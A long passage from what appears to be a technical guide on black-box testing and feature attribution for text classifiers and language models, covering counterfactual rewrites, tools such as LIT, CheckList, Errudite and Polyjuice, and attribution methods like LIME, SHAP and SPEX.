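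The choice of embedding determines which example counts as nearest. An embedding that mainly reflects topic might return a favourable review of the same film, while one that mainly reflects wording might return a similarly phrased sentence about something else. The similarly phrased sentence would be more useful to a developer testing whether the classifier handles negation.

The What-If Tool doesn't draw partial dependence plots for features whose values are all unique, so they aren't available for whole sentences. The developer can still edit the text, for example by deleting "n't" from a review, then rerun the model and compare the scores, although each edit tests only one sentence.

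### Edits that describe nobody

Changing only one value can produce a very unlikely record. If a user plots the score of a 45-year-old with a doctorate as age varies, the line begins with a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model still returns a score, but it had few or no such people to learn from. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that methods of this kind run into this problem when features depend on each other, and that the results can mislead.

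An evenly spaced grid can cause the same problem even when features are independent. In the census data, most of the default values for capital gain fall in a range that contains very few people. The paper recommends checking for dependence between features before interpreting a plot. Another option is an accumulated local effects plot, which averages the effect of small changes among records with similar values. These plots can be hard to read when features interact.

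The nearest counterfactual example avoids this problem because it is a real record. But it usually differs from the original in several ways, as the census neighbour did in age, hours and capital gain, so the user can't tell which difference changed the prediction. *NICE* combines the two approaches by mixing values from the original and its neighbour until the prediction changes. The mixture stays closer to the original than the neighbour does, but it may not describe a real person.

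### A change in the score is not an effect in the world

Editing an input is an experiment on the model. If only the capital gain changes and the score rises, the change in capital gain caused the rise. This doesn't mean that a larger capital gain would cause the person to earn more, which is why *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against using partial dependence plots to answer causal questions. In the census walkthrough, the linear classifier's score keeps rising with age up to 72. As Google PAIR notes, earnings don't keep growing once people retire, but a simple linear model can't represent the downturn.

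*CAFÉ* (2025), which describes a way to test models through their inputs and outputs, distinguishes the direct effect of changing an input from the total effect. If a user changes a person's education from high school to a doctorate, the What-If Tool leaves occupation and working hours unchanged, so the new score reflects only the direct effect of the education field on the prediction. To estimate the total effect, the user would also have to change any other features that the extra education would have altered, which requires assumptions about how the features influence each other.

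A model that predicts well on test data can still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. In one case in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models gave considerable weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the outcome. They did well on the test data because the variable was correlated with the outcome, but they did badly at predicting the effect of changing it.

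Readers could make the same mistake with the Boston study. Kumar and colleagues wrote that in one matched pair, a different officer "resulted in one person being frisked or searched and another being let off". But the pair is two separate encounters, and the officers may have worked different shifts or had assignments that involved more searches. The officer ID could stand in for any such circumstance missing from the records. The students cautioned that their model might not represent police behavior well.

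## Rewriting sentences as tests

A user can raise the age in a census record by one year and see how the score changes. Words have no such scale, so someone testing the film-review classifier has to choose each replacement by its meaning. A single edit can also break the grammar. Deleting "is" from "The film is good" leaves a fragment, and if the score then falls, the odd wording may be the cause. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) describes the same problem for attribution methods that alter the input. When the altered text is unnatural, the attributions partly reflect the model's prior tendencies instead of the features that drive its predictions.

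An edit may also change the correct answer. This complicates testing, but the new answer is easier to work out for text than for tables. Any reader can see that "The film isn't good" is a negative review, but nobody knows what a particular person would have earned with a different education. The developer can therefore decide in advance what the model should do with a rewritten sentence and count the result as a pass or a failure.

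Suppose a review reads "Anna Berg's new film is good". Its label is "positive" and the classifier gives it 0.93. The developer writes one version with a negation and another in which only the director's name is different:

| Rewrite | Correct label | If the prediction stays positive | If the prediction becomes negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg's new film isn't good" | Negative | The model missed this negation | The model is right, though it may just treat "n't" as a negative word |
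| "David Cole's new film is good" | Positive | The name doesn't decide this prediction | The model relies on the name, probably because of a spurious correlation |

A third rewrite, "Anna Berg's new film isn't bad", helps to show whether the model handles "n't" as negation or just counts it as a negative word. A model that counts negative words would score the sentence very low, although it is mildly favourable. If changing the name lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.55, that would be a warning even though the predicted label stayed the same. The developer also has to check the prediction for the original sentence, because a model that labels every review negative would pass the negation test.

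### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser-based Google program that combines such edits with charts and slices like those in the What-If Tool. The top half of the screen has a table of sentences, an editor for the selected sentence and a map that places sentences with similar embeddings close together. Tabs in the bottom half show predictions, attributions and accuracy figures. If the user selects a cluster on the map, LIT recomputes the accuracy for those sentences alone. The 2020 version could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

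To compare a rewrite with its original, the user edits the sentence and presses "Add and Compare". Many of the panels then split in two and show results for both versions. LIT keeps track of which rewrite came from which original, so the user can step through the pairs. It also has generators that write new versions automatically. PAIR's *Components and Features*, part of the tool's documentation, describes most of these:

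| Generator | What it does to a sentence | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacer | Makes substitutions that the user lists, such as "great" to "terrible" | Inputs and outputs |
| Scrambler | Puts the words in random order | Inputs and outputs |
| Back-translation | Translates the sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase | Inputs and outputs, plus a separate translation model |
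| Ablation Flip | Drops words to try to change the prediction | Inputs and outputs |
| HotFlip | Swaps as few words as possible to change the prediction | Gradients and the table of word embeddings |

HotFlip uses gradients to guess which swap will work. Let *s* be the model's score for the class it now predicts, *e<sub>i</sub>* the embedding of the word in position *i*, and *e<sub>w</sub>* the embedding of a possible replacement *w*. The estimated change in the score is

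$$\Delta s\approx(e_w-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}s$$

One gradient calculation can rank every word in the vocabulary as a possible replacement, which makes the search fast. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, and swapping a word is a large change, so only running the model on the new sentence can confirm the effect.

The formula also ignores grammar and meaning. HotFlip might replace "good" with "bad", in which case the prediction should change, or with an unrelated word that makes the review nonsensical. LIT therefore holds generated sentences in a staging area, where the user can correct their labels before adding them to the dataset.

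The embedding map, the attention display and the gradient-based attributions also need a model's internals. A customer of a paid service could still use the table, the editor, the side-by-side view and every generator in the table except HotFlip.

### Negation and pronouns in LIT

Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film-review sentences for "not" to find out how a BERT sentiment classifier handled negation. The model classified all 56 matches correctly. They then edited one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive.

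Both responses are what one would expect from a model that can handle negation, but they come from a single sentence. The perfect score of 56 out of 56 is also compatible, by the Wilson interval, with a true error rate of up to about 6%, even for sentences of the same kind.

Tenney and colleagues' second case concerned coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The technician told the customer that she had fixed the phone", "she" is the technician, and changing "she" to "he" should not change the answer. They loaded Winogender, a dataset of such sentences, and selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women. When the correct answer was the person with the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. The sentences differ only in the pronoun, so differences in sentence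 difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

### LIT and models that write text

LIT had some ability to examine text generators from the start. In one of the 2020 case studies, a summarisation model wrongly wrote that a cricketer had lost the captaincy to a "former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar embeddings, and these contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times. The phrase may therefore have come from word patterns in the training text. This kind of search requires access to both the model's embeddings and its training data.

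The tool now handles images and tables too, and PAIR has renamed it the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. Google's tutorial *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* explains how to connect LIT to Gemini, the company's family of commercial models. Users can edit a prompt, run generators on it and compare the answers from two prompts or two models. Attribution works only for models that users host themselves, such as Gemma, Llama 2 or Mistral.

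PAIR describes LIT's support for text generation as "not quite as mature" as its support for classification. One difficulty is that a written answer has no predicted class for an edit to change. LIT can calculate BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference text, but the user has to read both answers to judge whether an edit made an important difference. Development also seems to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms lists version 1.3.1 of *lit-nlp*, now almost two years old, as the latest release. The tutorial's examples use Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, which are long out of date, though a programmer can connect a newer model with a short Python wrapper.

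### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, got much worse results for negation from a similar BERT classifier. It was 91.5% accurate on validation sentences with some form of negation, but it failed 84.8% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and 74.0% of tests like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, failed 7.2% and 30.2%. Subject matter may explain part of the gap between validation and test results, since both models learned from film reviews and the tests concern air travel. Still, a model that does well on the negations in a dataset can do badly on other ordinary ones.

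These tests came from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues adapted from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The user lists capabilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and tries to write three types of test for each. The table gives an example of each type, with failure rates for three commercial sentiment services in November 2019:

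| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple sentences with known labels | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Invariance: an edit that shouldn't change the prediction | Replace one person's name with another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Directional expectation: an edit that should move the score a certain way, or at least not the opposite way | Add "You are lame" to a tweet; the score shouldn't become more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

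In the Anna Berg example, changing the director's name is an invariance test, and the negated review can serve as a minimum-functionality test. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 would pass. Invariance and directional tests need no labels because they compare two predictions, so the researchers could run them on unlabelled tweets to airlines.

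For minimum-functionality tests, the user can write a template with slots such as a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and CheckList fills in every combination. A language model can suggest words for the slots. Ten choices for each of the three slots give 1,000 sentences, but they all test the same construction, so a model that fails every one may still handle negation in other constructions.

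Passing a test can be equally narrow evidence. All three services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that they may still be unfair, just not enough to fail a very simple test. One of the research models failed, always predicting "negative" when the sentence contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" for "Asian" or "straight".

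The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service later spent about five hours using CheckList on their own model. They had already tested it extensively, including with benchmarks for negation, but they still found many bugs they hadn't known about.

### Errudite

CheckList starts from what a model ought to be able to do, while Errudite, an interactive tool for error analysis, starts from the mistakes the model has already made. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers in which researchers had sorted errors by hand. The researchers had read between 50 and 200 errors per paper, often less than 5% of the total, and had usually ignored the correct answers.

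In Errudite, the user defines a group of examples with a query, such as "questions longer than 20 tokens", and the tool finds every match in the dataset. Writing the query forces the user to be precise. When ten experts tried to turn the same published description of an error type into queries, their groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors.

The main case was BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One question asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The passage names Murray Gold, who arranged the theme in 2005, and John Debney, who arranged it in 1996. BiDAF wrongly chose Debney. Four of the ten experts suspected that BiDAF was prone to errors when the passage contained another name, date or number of the same type as the answer. A query for wrong answers that fit this description found 192, or 5.7% of all errors.

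BiDAF's correct answers count against the suspicion, although these 192 errors seem to support it when taken alone. When the answer was a name, date or similar item, BiDAF was exactly right 80% of the time, and 79% of the time when the passage also contained other items of the same type. Wu and colleagues also cite its 88% accuracy when it chose an answer of the right type, but this is weaker evidence because restricting the count to the right type removes only wrong answers, which is bound to raise accuracy.

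The competitors could still be responsible for the 192 errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a rule that replaced the model's wrong answer with "#" in every passage, and ran BiDAF again:

- In 91 cases, just under half, it switched to the correct answer.
- In 56 cases it chose another wrong answer, almost always of the same type.
- In the other 45 it selected the same place in the passage, although this now contained only "#".

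In the 45 cases, something other than the competing name must have influenced the model's answer, perhaps the surrounding words. The 91 cases are good evidence that the competing name had kept the model from choosing the correct answer, though a stray "#" is unnatural text and could itself affect the model's answer. A few of the experts worried about such side effects. Replacing "John Debney" with an ordinary phrase like "the studio" would be a useful second check.

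### Polyjuice

*Polyjuice* proposes edits to a sentence, which users of CheckList and Errudite have to think of themselves. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built it by training GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user enters a sentence and can add one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete", and use blanks to mark where the change should go. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one", which a person writing negations by hand might not think of.

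Polyjuice doesn't determine whether a rewrite changes the correct label, so people have to label its output. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the rewrites kept the original label. *AutoCAD* (2022) treats the need for human labels as a drawback, but it also notes that rewriting by hand is expensive and can introduce new spurious correlations, because annotators tend to make similar edits. For one task, labelling a rewrite took a median of 10 seconds, compared with about two minutes to write one from scratch.

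Wu and colleagues used the rewrites whose label had changed to test existing models. A sentiment classifier was right on 93.8% of the original sentences and 84.9% of the rewrites, but it got both the original and its rewrite right in only 76.1% of pairs. Accuracy fell further, from 91.6% to 72.3%, in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That model got both the original and its rewrite right in 56.4% of pairs.

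One rewrite is rarely enough, as an example from this second task shows. The first sentence described a woman holding a baby by a window, and the second was "This woman is looking out the window." The correct answer is "neutral" because she may or may not be looking out, and negating the second sentence doesn't change that. The model gave the right answer for "is not looking" but predicted a contradiction for "isn't looking".

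To test whether the model had trouble with "n't", Wu and colleagues generated negations for 895 examples that it had correctly classified as neutral. "Not" and "n't" each changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing "the" or "a" with "no" changed the prediction in 92.8% of cases. The 92.8% isn't an error rate, because a negation can create a real contradiction and some of the changes were probably correct.

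### Rewrites from large language models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the quality of Polyjuice's output reflects this. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, a 2022 paper on testing how models respond to references to social groups, used Polyjuice as a comparison and reported that some of its sentences contained leftover markers such as "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

By 2025, researchers were asking large language models for rewrites instead. The prompt typically contains the sentence, the label that the new version should have and a few worked examples. It can also list the words with the highest attributions as the ones to change. A program then runs the classifier on the rewrite to check whether the prediction has flipped. These rewrites are usually more natural than Polyjuice's, but many don't change the prediction. Methods guided by gradients tend to change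 it more often, because they search for whatever the classifier responds to.

A rewrite that doesn't flip the prediction can still be useful, depending on its purpose. Suppose a language model turns a favourable review into "I kept checking my watch" and the classifier still predicts "positive". The rewrite fails to explain what would change the prediction, but it succeeds as a test because it is a negative review that the classifier gets wrong.

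A language model can also check whether a rewrite is grammatical and assign its label. This costs much less than paying annotators, but the checker may mislabel the same constructions that the model under test does. If both label "isn't bad" as negative, the error will look like a correct answer. A sample is therefore worth labeling by hand, especially from the rewrites on which the two models agree.

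### Measuring the quality of a rewrite

Four measures are common, and a generator can do well on any one of them while producing useless text:

| Measure | How to calculate it | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of rewrites that change the model's prediction | Replace the review with an unrelated hostile one |
| Closeness | The number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, relative to its length | Change a comma |
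| Fluency | Readers' ratings, or the probability that a language model gives the sentence | Return the original sentence |
| Correctness of the new label | The share of rewrites for which people confirm the intended label | Use only the most obvious negations |

Improving one measure often makes another worse. When Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with RoBERTa, which was limited to replacing single words, RoBERTa's rewrites were less varied but closer to the originals, with an average edit distance of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for Polyjuice. Polyjuice discards a rewrite if GPT-2 finds it much less probable than the original. A stricter cut-off would remove more nonsense, but also some surprising, fluent sentences, which may be the most useful tests.

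People face the same trade-off. In another part of the Polyjuice work, two graduate students tried to write sentences that would make a model respond unexpectedly. An independent reader judged that 85% of the students' sentences were probably written by a native speaker, compared with 95% of the sentences that Polyjuice generated and a program selected for the same purpose. The students sometimes resorted to ungrammatical or meaningless text to get a surprising result.

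The flip rate is impossible to interpret without the correct labels. If a generator changes only directors' names, every flip is a mistake, so a good classifier would have a flip rate near zero. The rate would be near 100% if the generator instead reversed the meaning of each review. If a generator does both, the flip rate could be 50% for an excellent classifier or for one that gets half of each kind wrong, so developers should calculate the rate separately for rewrites that change the correct label and rewrites that don't.

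## Measuring which words matter to a prediction

Each rewrite in the previous section tests something the developer already suspected, such as a missed negation or a reliance on a director's name. A feature attribution scores every word in the sentence, so it can point her to words she hadn't thought to test. Attribution methods that use only queries hide some of the words, run the model on the rest and compare its scores. They differ in which words they hide together and in how they combine the results.

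Two words are enough to show why this matters. Suppose the film classifier gives "not good" and its parts these scores for the class "positive":

| Words kept | Positive score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one word, reruns the model and subtracts the new score from the original. Suppose a text containing "not" and "good" scores 0.1. Deleting "not" raises the score to 0.9, so "not" gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Deleting only "good" raises it to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3.

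Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentiment classifiers and listed the words whose deletion most improved the prediction. One was "lacks", from a favourable review that began "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". Another was "shame", from a favourable review of a film that evoked that emotion. Such lists help with error analysis because they show where a model relies on a word's usual tone regardless of context.

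Leave-one-out can miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and deleting either word leaves the score at 0.95, both words get an importance of zero.

### LIME

LIME deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it four years before CheckList. For a sentence, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with a random selection of words deleted.
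2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

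Here *x* is the original sentence, *z* is a copy, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept, and *f* is the model under study. *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the explanation to a set number of words so a person can read it.

A two-word phrase has only four versions, so LIME could run the model on all of them. If the versions had equal weights, the fit would give −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". If the full phrase had a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the fit would give −0.66 and −0.16. The sign for "good" therefore depends on σ, a setting that few users will think about.

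LIME can still expose an obvious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a spurious correlation that was also present in the held-out data, so measuring accuracy on that data could not reveal it.

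### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Applied to text, it starts from no words and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A word's score is the average change when it is added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* words, and *S* is any group of words that doesn't include word *i*. The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it after "good" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, so its average effect is −0.45. Adding "good" first raises the score by 0.40, and adding it after "not" lowers it by 0.30, so its average effect is +0.05.

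The two values add up to −0.40, exactly the difference between "not good" and the empty text, while the leave-one-out scores add up to −1.10. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call matching this difference local accuracy. They also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet both requirements and a technical condition on absent words.

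The exact calculation needs the model's score for every subset of words. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets instead. It fits a linear model much as LIME does, but it forces the fit to be exact for the full and the empty text, and gives every other subset the weight

$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

This favours subsets that keep nearly all of the words or nearly none. Fitted to every subset, the regression returns the exact Shapley values.

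### What one score per word hides

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value give "good" opposite signs, but neither is wrong. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" only when "not" is already present, where "good" makes the text more negative. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of "good" alone, which is positive.

Neither pair of scores tells the developer that the two words work together. On its own, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "good" raises it by 0.4, so if the effects simply added up, "not good" would score 0.8. It scores 0.1. The gap is the interaction between the words:

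$$f(\text{not good})-f(\text{not})-f(\text{good})+f(\text{none})=0.1-0.4-0.9+0.5=-0.7$$

That is larger than either Shapley value. A developer who sees +0.05 for "good" could easily conclude that the word has no effect on the model's output, although it changes the score by at least 0.3 in every context.

### Sufficient Input Subsets

Some methods return a group of words instead of a score for each. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for a sufficient input subset, a small set of words that keeps the model's score above a chosen threshold when all other words are hidden. The search hides words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the score least, until none is left. It then restores words in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold.

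For "not good", the score to preserve is the negative one, which is 0.9 for the phrase, 0.6 for "not" alone and 0.1 for "good" alone. With a threshold of 0.8, the subset must contain both words, so the result shows a combination that the separate scores don't show. With a threshold of 0.55, "not" would be enough.

After finding one subset, the algorithm hides it and searches the rest of the text for another. In a beer review that praised the aroma at length, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets, each enough to keep the prediction. Leave-one-out might have given all of these words low scores, because the remaining words would make up for any single deletion. Every word in a subset is needed for that subset to keep the prediction, but the search is greedy and may miss a smaller subset.

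### Gradients as an alternative

A user who can read gradients needs far fewer runs of the model. Multiplying each word's gradient by its embedding and summing the products gives every word an importance score from a single backward pass. These scores can mislead when the model is very confident, because the prediction's score may hardly respond to small changes in a word's embedding even though deleting the word would lower it a lot. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient at several points between a neutral baseline and the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used 20 such points. The intermediate points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to actual words, and the result depends on the baseline. Carter and colleagues also cite evidence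 that many gradient methods are sensitive to how a network is implemented and how its inputs are scaled.

### Queries and random variation

The cost of the query methods varies enormously. For a sentence of 20 words:

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 |
| Sufficient Input Subsets | About 210 for the first subset |
| LIME | Set by the user; 5,000 in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' timing examples |
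| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

For 872 sentences of this length, leave-one-out would take about 18,000 queries, compared with 872,000 for LIME at 1,000 copies each.

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute but adds error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured this error on a special type of text classifier whose Shapley values can be computed almost exactly. Kernel SHAP's largest error in a text was typically 10% to 43% of the largest attribution, depending on the dataset. For an older sampling method, the range was 16% to 84%. Errors of that size can easily reorder the words in the middle of a ranking.

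LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different scores for the same sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism in the later literature. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. A better check is to run LIME with several seeds and ignore differences between words that are no larger than the differences between runs. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem if the model gives the same score each time.

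### What replaces a deleted word

A program can delete a word or replace it with a neutral baseline, such as a mask token, a vector of zeros or the average embedding. Carter and colleagues found that averages and randomly sampled values affected predictions about equally, while zeros changed them more. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a relevant feature can become irrelevant under a different baseline.

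The "not good" example depends on such a choice too. If the classifier gave the empty text 0.3 instead of 0.5, the Shapley value of "good" would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and that of "not" from −0.45 to −0.35. The leave-one-out scores wouldn't change, because they don't use the empty text.

Odd wording can distort attributions, as it can distort tests with edited sentences. LIME and SHAP delete several words at once, which often leaves fragments like "film though will it". Leave-one-out has less of this problem because it keeps most of the sentence intact. SHAP's usual approximation also treats words as independent, as if "Angeles" were no more likely after "Los" than after any other word.

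Filling the gaps with another language model's suggestions produces more natural text, but the measured effect of a word then depends on its replacement. If "very" replaces "not" in "the film is not good", the comparison is between "not" and "very". If the model suggests "not" again, the word appears to have no effect.

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered these disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

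Results on language models are similar. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods. LIME and SHAP, one of the two pairs that agreed most, had an average agreement score of only 0.31. The score was as low as 0.036 for LIME and occlusion, which hides parts of the input in turn. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a gradient method to rank the same written explanations by how well they matched the model's attributions. The same explanation ranked first under both methods for only about a fifth of 10,880 questions.

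In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on biographies that a language model had written from lists of facts. LIME's top-ranked fact was among the leading ones under leave-one-out 76% of the time, compared with 12% for a method that traces the model's attention weights through its layers. But in this test, LIME and leave-one-out both hid facts and measured the drop in the answer's probability, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

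Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one has failed. The "not good" scores differ even though every number in the table is exact. A developer who gets conflicting attributions should first rule out sampling noise and different replacements for the hidden words. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from a difference in what the methods measure, which the developer can often identify by deleting the disputed words, separately and together.

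### Scoring a written answer

A classifier returns a number, but a model that writes a summary returns text, and none of these methods can subtract one text from another. If the model's probabilities are available, the usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it remains as parts of the prompt disappear. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log probability over the answer's ℓ tokens:

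$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where *x* is the altered prompt and *y* is the original answer. With a service that returns only text, the program has to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures, BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, came closest to the attributions from log probabilities. Text-only scoring is noisier, since the model may simply phrase the same answer differently. Generating several answers to the unaltered prompt would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

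A relevant passage can get a low score if the model learned the same information in training. For example, removing "Paris is the capital of France" from a prompt will hardly affect the answer to a question about France's capital. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a simple rule for separating the prompt's contribution from that of the model's training. The rule discards negative leave-one-out scores, converts the rest to shares of the total, and credits the prompt only for passages with at least an average share. It is crude because if any score is positive, at least one passage will reach the average, however small its effect.

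### Long prompts

Scoring every word of a long document would take a lot of computation and produce results that are hard to read, so most methods score sentences or passages. MExGen, a system by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. For an article with 25 sentences of 20 words, leave-one-out would need 501 queries to score every word, but only 46 to score the sentences and then the words in one of them. This approach can miss a sentence in which the effects of two influential words cancel out.

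MExGen's version of LIME limits the number of altered prompts to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten times that number, and hides only a few units at a time. To compare it with SHAP's standard method for text, the researchers removed up to 20% of the input, most important parts first, and measured how far the answer's score fell. On one set of news summaries from a small model, MExGen scored 14.7 and SHAP scored 10.7. The scores were closer with a larger model on the same data, at 21.3 and 20.0, and on question answering, at 61.2 and 59.4. Plain leave-one-out also beat SHAP on question answering, with 59.9.

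Even Shapley values can be practical to compute when the units are whole documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, uses ten queries per document or one query for every possible subset of documents, whichever is fewer. Five documents need 32 queries, which gives exact values, and 20 documents need 200.

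Faster methods generally need more access to the model. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns how to combine a model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing text. It then scores a prompt in less than half the time the model takes to run once, while deletion methods need at least 32 runs for similar performance. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with prompt length. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number, and they proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The error guarantee requires gradients and higher derivatives, and holds only if the model responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. They tested the method on a model with about a billion parameters,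 which is very small by current standards.

Rezaee and colleagues' method uses only the text of a model's collected prompts and answers. It trains a smaller network to recognise which prompt sentences go with which answer sentences, then uses that network to train an interpreter that needs no further queries to the model. In the biography test, the fact the interpreter ranked first was among the leading facts under leave-one-out 58% of the time. Because the interpreter learns from observed pairs, it may pick a sentence that merely resembles the answer, so its choice is worth checking by deleting that sentence and querying the original model.

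### Scoring combinations of words

Methods for finding interactions directly address the problem in the "not good" example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as two separate favourable words, while SPEX scores them as a pair. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and far more larger groups, so testing them all is impractical. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to hide in order to identify them. It can handle about 1,000 words or passages, and it predicted the model's output on partly hidden text up to 20% better than single-word scores did.

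SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts that number by a factor of about ten by assuming that when a large group of words matters, some of its smaller parts usually do too. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. This improved the predictions by about 15% to 25% over a linear fit. The query budgets still ranged from 768 to 3,072 for a prompt of 64 sentences.

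On the long inputs in these tests, SHAP predicted the model's output on partly hidden text less accurately than guessing the average every time. That is a poor result for estimating what the model would do with half of the text missing, but it matters less for finding a few influential words, which is closer to what Shapley values are for.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model, with an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX attributed it to the combined effect of those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. A developer could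 test this by describing the same situation with a runaway cart and a switch.

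## Comparing the words a model uses with the words people mark

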